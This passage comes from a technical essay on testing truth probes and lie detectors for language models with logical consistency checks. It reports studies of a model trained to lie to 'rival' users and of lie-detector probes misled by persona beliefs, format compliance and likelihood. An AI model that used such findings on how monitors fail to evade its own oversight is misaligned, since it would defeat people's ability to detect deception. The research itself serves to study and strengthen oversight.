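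Both assumptions are doubtful for a single probe. A and "not A" usually share almost all their words, the same model processes them, and the same θ scores them. If the model has the fact wrong, the probe may well accept the false statement and reject the true one. Such errors produce no contradiction, so the formula overestimates accuracy. Suppose the probe is 70% accurate on each kind of statement but wrong about both in 20% of pairs, not the 9% that independence would imply. V is then 0.2, and the formula gives an accuracy of 89%.

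The results of Gorbett and colleagues suggest that such errors are common. On the same three datasets, when the probes of two models both accepted a false statement, both also rejected its true negation in 23–73% of cases. If each probe's errors on the two statements were independent, this rate would match how often both probes reject true statements in general. For a typical pair of models, both probes accepted the false statement in at most 15% of negation pairs, so independence would predict 15% or less if they rejected true statements about as often. But Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on both statements from each pair, which encourages consistent answers, so the errors may be less dependent in other probes.

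The assumption of equal accuracy is doubtful too, because probes often do worse on negations. If a probe's outputs on negations are random, about half of them will contradict its outputs on the affirmative statements, so V is about 0.5 however accurate the probe is on affirmative statements. The formula then gives an accuracy of 50%, even if the probe is right about 95% of the affirmative statements. Unequal accuracy can therefore make the estimate too low, while dependent errors make it too high, and V alone doesn't show which has happened.

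### Estimating accuracy from several classifiers

With more classifiers, researchers can relax these assumptions. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell (2014), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, studied classifiers that all answer the same yes–no question. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

g₁₂ = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

Here e₁ and e₂ are the two classifiers' error rates, and e₁₂ is the share of cases that both get wrong. We can treat a probe's verdict on A and the opposite of its verdict on "not A" as two such classifiers, and V is how often they disagree.

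If errors are independent, e₁₂ = e₁e₂, and the equation simplifies to

2g₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂)

Two classifiers give one equation with two unknown error rates, which is why the estimate from V also needed equal accuracy. Three classifiers give three equations with three unknowns, so

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2g₁₂ − 1)(2g₁₃ − 1) / (2g₂₃ − 1)

Suppose the agreement rates g₁₂, g₁₃ and g₂₃ are 0.74, 0.66 and 0.62. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 1 − 2e₁ = 0.8 and e₁ = 0.1, assuming the classifiers do better than chance. The same method gives e₂ = 0.2 and e₃ = 0.3.

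*A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) calls the 2014 solution for independent classifiers incorrect. It also objects that agreement rates discard information, since all N classifiers agree in only two of the 2ᴺ possible combinations of verdicts. The algebra above does follow if errors are independent across the whole dataset, but they rarely are.

Platanios, Blum and Mitchell saw this when they tried the method on NELL, a system that learns to sort noun phrases into categories, for example by deciding whether "Monongahela" is a river. Its classifiers used different evidence, such as a phrase's spelling or the verbs that occur with it. With three classifiers and the independence assumption, the estimated error rates were off by 2.82 percentage points, and some fell outside the possible range. Shared errors were roughly nine times as common as independence would predict,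 even though NELL's developers had tried to make the errors independent.

They then dropped the assumption. Without it, infinitely many combinations of individual and shared error rates fit the observed agreement, so they chose the one with the least dependence between errors. With four classifiers, this reduced the deviation to 0.49 points and ranked the classifiers correctly in all 15 categories. With only 50 examples per category, the deviation was 0.82 points. They call the deviation a mean but define it as a sum over the classifiers, so the typical error for one classifier may be smaller.

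The method did worse on brain scans of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, where the classifiers had to identify which of two passages matched a scan. The deviation was 4.36 points with eight classifiers and 10.97 with four.

You can't tell from agreement alone whether the classifiers are mostly right or mostly wrong, because the agreement rates would be the same if every true answer were reversed and each error rate e became 1 − e. A later paper also called *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) added logical constraints between categories, which can sometimes settle this. For example, nothing is both a city and an animal, and every cat is an animal. If one classifier labels a phrase a city and another labels it an animal, at least one of them is wrong.

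The method writes these facts as rules, such as "if the phrase is an animal and a classifier calls it a city, that classifier is making an error". Other rules connect each classifier's output to the true answer, and weaker rules assume that classifiers are usually right. Each rule can be partly satisfied, and a computer searches for the combination of true answers and error rates that violates the rules least overall.

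They tested it on 553,940 noun phrases with six classifiers. The total deviation in the estimated error rates was 0.152 for seven mutually exclusive categories, compared with 0.229 for the best competing method. For eleven categories that also included relations like "every bird is an animal", it was 0.180, compared with 0.291. If these totals are sums over the six classifiers, as the paper's definition implies, the estimates were off by an average of about 2.5 and 3 percentage points per classifier. The method also gave the best error estimates on datasets without constraints, so the constraints probably explain only part of its advantage.

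Truth probes are a harder case than NELL's classifiers, which drew on different evidence. Even probes on different models tend to make the same mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 498 combinations of two models and a dataset, and found positively correlated errors in at least 89% of them. They also tried the Dawid–Skene method, a standard way of estimating error rates from agreement, which assumes that errors are independent once the true answer is fixed. On film reviews, for most pairs of models, the method underestimated how often both probes accepted the same false statement.

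## How a wrong probe can pass

Some probes pass the negation check because the formula for their scores makes failure impossible. Other probes could fail the check but still pass when they are wrong about every statement, because swapping true and false throughout keeps each statement consistent with its negation. A probe may also track something other than truth that obeys the same logical laws, such as the opinions of a character in the text. Checking conjunctions and disjunctions exposes only some of these failures.

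### Scores that cannot fail

CCS makes its predictions by averaging two raw scores, and Schouten and colleagues score statements this way for every probing method they compare:

s(A) = ½[p(A) + 1 − p(not A)]

The same formula gives the negation a score of

s(not A) = ½[p(not A) + 1 − p(A)]

The negation check needs a probe's raw scores, because a useless probe can pass if its scores are averaged first. Averaging replaces each statement's score with the mean of that score and 1 minus the score of its negation, and does the same for the negation, so the two results always add up to 1. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to every affirmative statement and 0.8 to every negation. Its raw verdicts contradict each other in every pair, so V, the share of pairs with contradictory verdicts, is 100%. The averaged scores are 0.55 and 0.45, so V falls to zero, even though the probe now just accepts every affirmative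 statement. The averages are the coherent scores nearest to the raw ones, so averaging removes the contradictions the check is meant to find.

Averaged scores can still break the rules for compounds. But the averaged score for "A and B" also depends on the raw score for its negation, so the researcher has to write a negation for every compound as well.

A probe that scores the difference between two activations has the same problem. Let x⁺ be the activation for A and x⁻ the activation for "not A", and let the score for A be σ(θ·(x⁺ − x⁻)). Swapping the two statements reverses the sign of θ·(x⁺ − x⁻), and σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), so the two scores add up to 1 whatever θ is. With a nonzero intercept b, the sum would differ from 1, but the error would come from b, not from any conflict between the statements. Schouten and colleagues fit their logistic probe to such differences without an intercept.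 If someone then applies θ to one activation at a time and keeps the raw scores, the negation check works again.

Centring can also hide a real error, so the preprocessing should stay fixed. Suppose θ·x + b is 2 for true affirmative statements and −2 for false ones, and the word "not" adds 3. True negations then get 5 and false ones get 1, so the probe accepts every negation. If half the affirmative statements are true, the probe accepts both a statement and its negation in half the pairs. Subtracting each group's own mean from its activations removes the extra 3, and V falls to zero.

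The corrected probe is better, but the correction requires a batch of negations from the new dataset, so anyone who plans to score statements one at a time should check the uncorrected probe. Burns and colleagues normalised activations separately for each dataset when they tested how well CCS transfers, so their transfer results apply to corrected probes.

A CCS probe can fail the check, but its training makes passing more likely. Burns and colleagues ran the optimisation ten times for each probe and kept the run with the lowest loss. A low V on the training data, or on similar data, mostly shows that the optimisation worked. V is more informative on a new kind of statement, because training has not pushed those scores towards agreement.

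A probe that gives 0.5 to everything passes all the score-based checks described so far. Its scores on a negation pair add up to 1. When two statements each score 0.5, their conjunction may score from 0 to 0.5 and their disjunction from 0.5 to 1, so 0.5 is allowed for both. Both sides of the sum rule equal 1. The distance from coherence is zero because the scores match the probabilities that would result if all the affirmative statements were true together with probability 0.5 and all false otherwise.

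Checking mixed compounds would show that this probe is wrong. Whenever A is true, exactly one of "A and B" and "A and not B" is true, so p(A and B) + p(A and not B) must equal p(A). For the constant probe, the left side is 1 and the right side is 0.5. Looking at the spread of the scores is simpler, though.

### Scores that are backwards

Under global inversion, a probe classifies every true statement as false and every false statement as true. If p(A) and p(not A) add up to 1, then so do 1 − p(A) and 1 − p(not A). Inverting a probe also reverses both classifications in every pair, so V stays the same. V is therefore zero for a probe that is wrong about every statement, as it is for one that is right about every statement.

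Conjunctions can tell them apart, but only when one part is true and the other is false:

| Facts | Correct verdicts on A, B, "A and B" | Inverted verdicts | Are the inverted verdicts possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | true, true, true | false, false, false | Yes |
| Only A true | true, false, false | false, true, true | No |
| Only B true | false, true, false | true, false, true | No |
| Neither true | false, false, false | true, true, true | Yes |

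An inverted probe treats "and" as if it meant "or". When only A is true, it rejects A, accepts B and accepts "A and B", which is inconsistent because a conjunction requires both parts. The same error occurs when only B is true. Disjunctions also fail in both cases, because the probe accepts one part but rejects "A or B".

The same is true of scores. Suppose a probe gives 0.9 to A, 0.2 to B and 0.15 to "A and B". These scores are coherent, because the conjunction may have any score from 0.1 to 0.2. Inverting them gives 0.1, 0.8 and 0.85. The conjunction can now score at most 0.1, so its score of 0.85 is 0.75 too high. In general, if the original scores are coherent, the excess is the probability they give to only A being true or to only B being true, whichever is larger. Here these probabilities are 0.75 and 0.05.

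The sum rule can't detect inversion, even though it is an equality. In this example, the coherent score for "A or B" is 0.95, which inversion changes to 0.05. The inverted scores for the two compounds add up to 0.9, and so do those for the two parts. Inversion preserves the sum rule for any coherent scores.

The share of useful pairs, those in which exactly one part is true, depends on how many statements in the dataset are true. If half the statements are true, about half of randomly chosen pairs are useful. If 90% are true, about 18% of pairs are, and if all are true or all are false, none are. Combining each statement with its own negation avoids this problem, since exactly one of the two is true. "A and not A" should score 0, and an inverted probe would give it 1. However, such sentences are odd, and a probe might fail on them for other reasons.

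The accuracy bound from the previous section can be far above a probe's real accuracy. If impossible verdicts occur in half the triples, average accuracy over the triples is at most 83%, but a fully inverted probe has an accuracy of zero. The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. When the probe accepts exactly one of A and B, it should reject "A and B" and accept "A or B". If it usually does the opposite, it is probably inverted.

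Burns and colleagues suggested this test for CCS probes. They describe it in an appendix as possible in principle if the model can handle conjunctions, but they report no experiment there.

The test assumes that the probe treats compounds the same way as simple statements. A probe might instead give every compound a low score just because the sentences are longer. Its scores on conjunctions would then suggest that its scale is the right way round, while its scores on disjunctions would suggest that the scale is backwards. Using both kinds of compound guards against mistaking an effect of sentence length for evidence about the scale's direction.

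In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Dylan Jayabahu describes an almost complete inversion. The prompt gives a language model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the real value and a rival the opposite one. Jayabahu trained Google's Gemma-2-9B on this game with reinforcement learning until it gave the false value in every rival trial of the evaluation.

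Jayabahu then fitted a probe for the real value using only ally trials, where the real value and the prescribed answer are the same. On rival trials they are opposites. At the final layer, the probe's AUROC on rival trials averaged 0.006 over three training runs, so it ranked the trials almost perfectly backwards. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial had an AUROC of 1.000, although it was fitted to about twice as many examples. The real value could therefore be read from that layer, but the first probe seems to have tracked the prescribed answer instead.

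More testing on ally trials would not have revealed the problem. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes were perfectly accurate on held-out ally trials, but on the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986.

These experiments did not include a negation check. Each trial gives one activation, from which the probe reads the secret value, so there is no statement and negation to compare. But it is possible to work out what the checks would show if a probe followed the prescribed answer to separate yes–no questions. Suppose that a first value is 1 and a second is 0. The prescribed answers for a rival are:

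- "Is the first value 1?" No.
- "Is the first value 0?" Yes.
- "Is the second value 1?" Yes.
- "Are both values 1?" Yes.

The first two answers are consistent, so the negation check would find nothing. The last answer contradicts the first, so a conjunction check would expose the inversion. Reversing each answer separately doesn't produce a consistent false story. A liar telling a consistent story would answer "No" to the last question, which would remove the contradiction.

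### Other features that obey logic

V stays the same if a probe's verdicts are reversed on every pair, or on any selection of pairs. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves two theorems about CCS that make this precise.

The first theorem starts with any rule h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, even an arbitrary one such as whether the question has an even number of letters. It then defines a probe with p(x⁺) = h for the "Yes" version and p(x⁻) = 1 − h for the "No" version. This probe's predictions are the same as h, and its CCS loss is zero, the lowest possible, because one score in each pair is 1 and the other is 0.

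The second theorem applies to any CCS probe, even an imperfect one. Replacing both of a question's scores with 1 minus their old values changes the probe's answer. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum changes from 1.1 to 0.9, but its squared difference from 1 is still 0.01. Farquhar and colleagues use a corrected confidence loss that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike, so it doesn't change either. Repeating the replacement for selected questions can produce any set of answers at exactly the same loss.

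Both theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions, but not that a linear probe could represent them or that training would find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS and two other methods that use no labels learn in practice. The other methods were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the data vary most, and k-means, which sorts the data into clusters.

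In the first experiment, researchers gave Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, two versions of each film review, one labelled "positive" and the other "negative". They randomly chose "Banana" or "Shed" for each review and added that word to the end of both versions. All three methods fell to 50% accuracy in predicting whether a review was positive. PCA and k-means mostly predicted the added word instead, and a substantial number of the CCS probes predicted it perfectly. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values.

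A random word is an artificial distraction, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert on film reviews and said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion well but the review's real sentiment badly. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes may instead have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed a similarly clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times.

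In a third experiment, the prompt only implied what Alice would say. In its examples, Alice sorted texts by topic and was correct except when the text was about a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla predicted Alice's wrong answer, though they still did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the right answer on the company texts, and the failure did not appear with T5-FLAN-XXL.

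These experiments show that a real language model can contain prominent features that a consistency rule cannot distinguish from truth. They do not show that ordinary truth probes would make the same mistakes, because logistic regression with labels worked well in all of them.

The consistency rule may not contribute much to CCS. PCA doesn't use the rule, but Farquhar and colleagues found that PCA and CCS agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. In Burns and colleagues' original experiments, a version of PCA averaged 70.1% accuracy, about one percentage point below CCS.

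Huben had already suggested in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* (2022) that CCS might find other "truth-like" features. Burns replied by email that in practice the method seemed to work and not to find stranger features, and Huben was satisfied. The experiments with Alice are evidence against Burns's view, at least for prompts that contain someone else's opinion.

### What compounds could exclude

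The theorems concern negation pairs. Conjunctions and disjunctions add constraints, but they don't restrict the verdicts on the simple statements. If A and B are logically unrelated, any combination of verdicts on them is possible. A probe that is wrong about both can still pass every check if its verdicts on "A and B" and "A or B" follow from its wrong verdicts on A and B. Compounds are still useful because many features of a text don't combine the way truth values do.

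A probe that tracks the added word is easy to catch. If "Banana" or "Shed" appeared at random after each of A, B and "A and B", the probe's three verdicts would be independent coin flips. Four of the eight combinations are logically impossible, so about half the triples would break the rules. Farquhar and colleagues also expect that methods with more consistency rules could avoid such trivial distractions.

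The following table works out what would happen if a probe's scores followed each of several other features exactly:

| Feature | Negation pairs | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole text | Usually fail | Usually pass | Usually fail |
| Average probability per word | Usually fail | Usually fail | Usually fail |
| Share of people who believe the statement, if each person is consistent | Pass | Pass | Pass |
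| Beliefs of one consistent character | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The probability of a text is how likely a language model is to produce those words. The probabilities of a statement and its negation, as texts, need not add up to 1. "A and B" contains the words of both statements, so it is usually less probable than either one, as the conjunction rule requires. But "A or B" is usually less probable too, even though it is at least as likely to be true as either statement. Someone who tested only conjunctions could therefore mistake the probability of the text for the probability that it is true.

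Averaging over the words removes most of the effect of length. The average for a compound then tends to lie between the averages for its two parts, which is too high for a conjunction and too low for a disjunction, unless the parts have about the same average.

A probe that tracks common opinion is harder to exclude. If every person either believes or rejects each statement and is perfectly consistent, each person's beliefs describe one possible set of facts. The shares of people who believe the statements are then a weighted average of these sets, so they meet the definition of coherent scores. Real people are less consistent, and testing compound statements might reveal this. It would also expose a probe that measures how familiar a sentence is, because joining two familiar claims with "and" can make a sentence that hardly anyone has seen.

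Mixtures of truth and opinion are a further possibility. Levinstein and Herrmann argued in 2023 that consistency properties alone cannot guarantee that a method has identified truth, as Farquhar and colleagues note. To see why, take the feature "true and commonly believed", and let C mean that A is commonly believed. Then

Pr(A and C) + Pr(not A or not C) = 1

because the second expression is the negation of the first. A probe that scores A by the first expression and "not A" by the second passes the negation check, although it does not measure truth. The same equation holds for any other property in place of C.

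This is a valid objection to using negation pairs as proof that a probe tracks truth, but it requires a probe that applies different rules to affirmative and negated sentences. A probe that applied the affirmative rule to both would reject both A and "not A" whenever A was true but few people believed it.

Disjunctions could also expose the mixture. Suppose that A is a little-known truth and B is a popular falsehood. The probe rejects A because few people believe it, and B because it is false. But "A or B" is true because of A, and people who believe B should also believe "A or B". The probe therefore accepts the disjunction after rejecting both parts.

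No set of logical rules can exclude the beliefs of a consistent character, because the rules test only whether beliefs describe a possible world. A character who believes that the Earth is flat and draws the right conclusions from this has beliefs that pass. This is Farquhar and colleagues' main argument against adding more consistency rules to CCS. They expect powerful models to simulate the beliefs of many agents, because this helps predict what those agents will write.

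Burns suggested that only a few features would pass consistency tests, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short, since internet text reflects the views of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Neither side has counted these features. The disagreement matters more when a probe passes than when it fails, because a violation proves that the probe made an error however many consistent features the model contains.

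### Lie detectors that followed something else

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested whether existing probes follow features like these. They had three language models play 15 characters whose beliefs conflict with the facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. They also collected each model's correct answers to the same questions when it acted as an ordinary assistant.

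At first, the false answers appeared after the character's prompt and the true answers after the assistant's prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting which prompt was used. Both answers were then placed after the character's prompt to remove this clue.

They also built three tests that set truth against another feature:

- **Likelihood:** A series of examples rewards false answers, so the model comes to consider the false answer more likely than the true one.
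- **Persona belief:** The prompt describes a character called Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, but it leaves the model free to disagree with her.
- **Compliance:** The prompt demands a particular format, such as square brackets. The true answer breaks the format, as in "(13)" for 7 + 6, and the false answer "[11]" obeys it.

The table gives AUROCs for four of the nine existing probes and for a new one that von Klinski and colleagues built, all on Llama 3.3 70B. A value below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank false answers above true ones.

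| What the probe was fitted to | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
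| New mixture of statements and questions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two of the existing probes in the table fell below chance once both answers followed the same prompt. Likelihood and persona belief misled only some probes, but eight of the nine existing probes scored below chance on the compliance test. The ninth scored 0.956 on that test but fell below chance on two of the other tests, including a score of 0.000 on persona belief.

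The first two probes in the table did very badly on compliance, even though their training data included both affirmative and negated statements, which should encourage consistent scores.

The main experiments did not compare a probe's scores for a statement and its negation, so they do not show whether V would have given a warning. The paired answers, such as "7 × 6 is 42" and "7 × 6 is 13", are not negations of each other, because two different answers to a multiplication problem can't both be true but can both be false.

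The tests would probably give different results. A probe that followed Nora's beliefs would accept "7 × 6 is 13" and reject "7 × 6 is not 13", which is consistent. A probe that followed compliance would accept both sentences if both had the required format, so the negation check would expose it. In the game that rewards false answers, a probe that followed likelihood might be inverted one answer at a time, as with the answers prescribed for a rival. Conjunctions could then reveal a contradiction if the model also assigned high likelihood to false answers about compound sentences.

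The new probe did better because its training data separated truth from compliance and likelihood. Von Klinski and colleagues added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, such as "always answer with No" before a question whose correct answer was "Yes". They included both answers and labelled each by whether it was factually correct. This method needs labels, and it can only separate truth from features that the researchers have thought of. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests but had an AUROC of 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other misleading features still to be found.

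## When a violation is a false alarm

A probe can also fail a check while working well on the statements people use it for. Its mistakes may all be on the negations, which the researcher wrote only for the check. Sometimes a statement and its supposed negation aren't opposites, and both verdicts are right. Scores can conflict because they are all too high or too low, even though they still rank true statements above false ones.

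### Negations as unfamiliar input

When researchers fit a probe only to affirmative statements, the negations in the check are a new kind of data for it. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) fitted probes to simple statements about which country a city is in and applied them to negated statements. In two base models, which had not been trained as assistants, the probes mostly scored false negations above true ones. The d′ values, a measure of sensitivity that is zero at chance, were −1.28 and −1.43, equivalent to AUROCs of about 0.18 and 0.16.

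These probes seem to have tracked whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of the word "not", which for affirmative statements is the same as tracking truth. Probes fitted to the negated statements separated true from false perfectly, so the models did represent whether those statements were true. After the first stage of assistant training, probes fitted to affirmative statements tended to score true negations above false ones, with AUROCs of about 0.69 and 0.98.

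False alarms of this kind are probably more common with weaker models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that probes fitted to affirmative statements failed on negations in all six topics tested with Llama-2-7B, but beat chance on all six with the much larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

The simplest control is to run the same check on statements with known answers. Suppose a probe is 95% accurate on known affirmative statements, but V is 0.40 when the researcher adds their negations. The probe is wrong about the affirmative statement in at most 5% of pairs, so it is wrong only about the negation in at least 35%. If V is 0.42 on the new dataset, that is little evidence of a new problem. A V of 0.70 would be more worrying, though negations on the new topic might be harder for the probe.

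### Ways of saying "not"

A researcher can negate "Paris is in France" in several ways. "Paris is not in France" and "It is not the case that Paris is in France" both end with the same word as the original. "The claim that Paris is in France is incorrect" ends with "incorrect", just before the full stop where many probes read the activation, so these probes may react to that word.

Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, measured how much such choices affect language models' answers. They asked 29 models whether one sentence follows from another, for example whether someone who is "probably" going to be at a party "might" be there. The table gives accuracy over all models:

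| Question | Affirmative form | Negated form |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true / false that…? | 71.0% | 58.4% |
| Is it probable / not probable that…? | 71.4% | 56.5% |
| Is it correct / incorrect that…? | 69.9% | 56.0% |
| Is it valid / invalid to conclude that…? | 67.6% | 48.8% |
| Does it follow / not follow that…? | 67.7% | 29.2% |

The affirmative forms differ by less than four percentage points, but the negated forms by 29. Hasan and colleagues also compared "incorrect" and "invalid" with "not correct" and "not valid". Accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with the separate "not", and 25 of 29 models did better with the prefix. With the separate "not", the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and its share of "yes" answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5%.

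These are answers to questions, not probe scores. "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, so a "yes" may mean "yes, it is correct". Statements don't have this ambiguity, so the gap between wordings may be smaller for probes.

Models that judge whether a picture matches its description provide similar evidence. *NegT2IBench* (2026) reports their agreement with human annotators on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. On statements that something is absent from the picture, the best judge scored 60.7 when the question was positive. Every judge did worse when the same questions were negated, with scores from 2.3 to 43.5. The human annotators also agreed with each other less on negated statements than on positive ones (59.7 compared with 73.3), so the correct answers for negated statements are less certain.

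Writing several negations of each statement helps show whether a violation comes from the wording. The negations all mean the same thing, so their scores should agree. If a probe gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.8 to three versions of its negation, the third wording probably caused the violation. If all three versions score 0.8, wording is a less likely cause, and the probe may not respond to negation in general.

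Another control is to insert a word that doesn't reverse the meaning. Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless token "ttt". *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) instead tests language models with an ordinary adverb and with double negations. Several models that passed its basic test, including the older bert-large, failed these controls.

Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a score of 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" a score of 0.6. If "Paris is really in France" also scores 0.6, the drop probably comes from adding a word rather than from the meaning of "not". An ordinary adverb is a fairer comparison than a nonsense word such as "ttt", which makes the whole sentence strange and could lower the score for that reason alone.

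### Sentences that are not opposites

Adding "not" to a sentence doesn't always negate it. "All the cities on the list are in France" and "All the cities on the list are not in France" are both false if only some of the cities are in France. A probe that labels both false is correct, but the check counts a violation. With "some" instead of "all", both sentences would be true.

"Not" can also apply to different parts of a sentence. "She did not move to Paris because she disliked Warsaw" could mean that she stayed where she was, or that she moved for another reason. Putting "It is not the case that" in front of the original sentence usually avoids this ambiguity, and it correctly negates sentences with "all" and "some". But the phrase is rare in ordinary text, so sentences that use it may be the least similar to those the probe was trained on.

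Negating a word with a prefix can also cause false alarms. A person can be neither "happy" nor "unhappy", so a probe can be correct to reject both. For the same reason, "not unhappy" doesn't have to mean "happy". *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) warns that a double negation does not always restore the original meaning.

Asking a language model to write the negations can introduce further errors. *Can large language models generate salient negative statements?* (2023) lists many supposedly negative statements, from both language models and people, that affirm something. One is "Acne is not just a teenage problem", which can be true at the same time as "Acne is a teenage problem".

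Vague terms can cause false alarms even when the grammar is right. Someone might reasonably reject both "A town of 30,000 people is large" and "A town of 30,000 people is not large". Statements about things that don't exist can cause the same problem. Bertrand Russell's example is "The present king of France is bald". France has no king, so many people would object equally to "The present king of France is not bald".

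A researcher can find such pairs by reading a sample of the contradictions. This doesn't require knowing which sentence is true, only whether exactly one of them must be. If a share f of all pairs turn out not to be real opposites, the upper limit on accuracy becomes

accuracy ≤ 1 − (V − f)/2

whenever V is larger than f. With V = 0.3 and f = 0.1, the limit is 90% instead of 85%.

### Statements that are neither true nor false

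A probe that can only answer "true" or "false" has to pick one even for statements that the model's knowledge neither supports nor contradicts. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) argue that these statements need a third verdict. They built a probe that can return "true", "false" or "neither".

To test this, the researchers needed statements that no model could have learned about. They generated invented names by copying the letter patterns of real ones, then removed any that turned up in databases, word lists or, for most kinds of name, a Google search. Of 500 invented city names, 219 remained. One resulting statement is "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". The three datasets, on cities, medicines and word definitions, contain 22,655 statements, of which 6,252 are labeled "neither". About half of the statements use a simple "not".

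The probe uses the activations at every token, not only the last. A first linear classifier finds the tokens that carry the strongest signal. The method keeps those in the part of the sentence that determines whether it is true, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia", and trains a second linear classifier on them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train one probe for each of three verdicts and convert the outputs into probabilities that add up to 1. They then use held-out labelled statements to turn the scores into a set of possible verdicts that contains the right one at least as often as a chosen rate. A set with more than one verdict indicates uncertainty.

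Across 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified "neither" statements as "true" or "false". The three-way probes did much better overall, and the new one transferred best to other datasets. The comparison somewhat favours the three-way probes, because only they were trained on "neither" examples.

The new probe's directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites either. They had an effective rank of 1.93, close to two full dimensions, whereas exact opposites would lie along one line. A low score for "true" therefore need not mean a high score for "false".

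With three verdicts, the negation rule changes. A statement and its negation should be equally likely to be "neither", and the remaining probability should be split between them:

p(A is true) + p(not A is true) + p(A is neither) = 1

Suppose the probe gives "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" 0.1 for "true", 0.1 for "false" and 0.8 for "neither", and gives its negation the same scores. The two scores for "true" add up to 0.2, which looks like a large error under the ordinary rule. The new rule also counts the 0.8 for "neither", so the total is 1 and there is no violation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad leave the same question for conjunctions to future work.

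Low scores for both a statement and its negation can still be a violation. A real but obscure city is either in a given country or not, so the probabilities of the two statements should add up to 1, however little the model knows. But the model's knowledge may support both statements only weakly. Two low scores are therefore a violation if the score is meant to measure probability, but not if it is meant to measure support. Whoever runs the check should decide beforehand which one it measures.

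Training labels for such statements can also affect verdicts on ordinary facts. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, retrained the same kind of probe on the same 16 models after relabelling some "neither" statements as true. They then counted how many true statements the original probe had accepted and the new one rejected:

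| Dataset | Invented names relabelled as true | Fictional names relabelled as true |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| Medicines | 4.5% | 0.6% |
| Word definitions | 32.7% | 4.1% |

The percentages are shares of all the true statements tested. The original probes had accepted only about 70% of the true word definitions, so when the invented words were relabelled, the probes stopped accepting almost half of the definitions they had accepted before.

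The word definitions dataset had the most invented statements relative to true ones, which may explain part of the large effect. That ratio can't explain all of it, because the dataset also had about as many fictional statements as true ones, and relabelling those had a much smaller effect. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since the fictional names probably appeared in the models' training data.

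Whether a statement about fiction counts as true depends on convention. Dies and colleagues treat a statement that Bikini Bottom, the home of SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean as "neither", while Ying and colleagues count "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" as true. Such statements are best left out of the check or reported separately. Running a few statements with invented names through the probe will show how it treats them.

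### Two meanings of "or"

The rules for disjunctions use the inclusive "or", but in everyday English, "or" often means "one or the other, but not both". The two readings differ only when both parts are true, in which case the exclusive reading makes the sentence false.

Suppose that p(A) = 0.9, p(B) = 0.8 and p(A and B) = 0.75. The inclusive "A or B" should score 0.95. The exclusive reading removes the case where both are true, which leaves 0.20. A probe that returns 0.20 is right about the exclusive sentence, but its score is 0.70 below the floor for the inclusive one. The sum rule also fails, because the compounds add up to 0.95 and the parts to 1.70. The difference, 0.75, is exactly p(A and B). In general, a probe that consistently reads "or" as exclusive satisfies a different rule:

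p(A or B) + 2p(A and B) = p(A) + p(B)

If the probe rejects "A or B" mainly when it accepts both A and B, it is probably following the exclusive reading of "or". Writing "A or B, or both" should then remove most of the violations. The researcher can also use statements that can't both be true, such as "Lyon is in France or Lyon is in Spain", because both readings then give the same answer. Ambiguity might be one reason Bao and colleagues' probes did worse on disjunctions than on conjunctions in some topics.

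### Scores on the wrong scale

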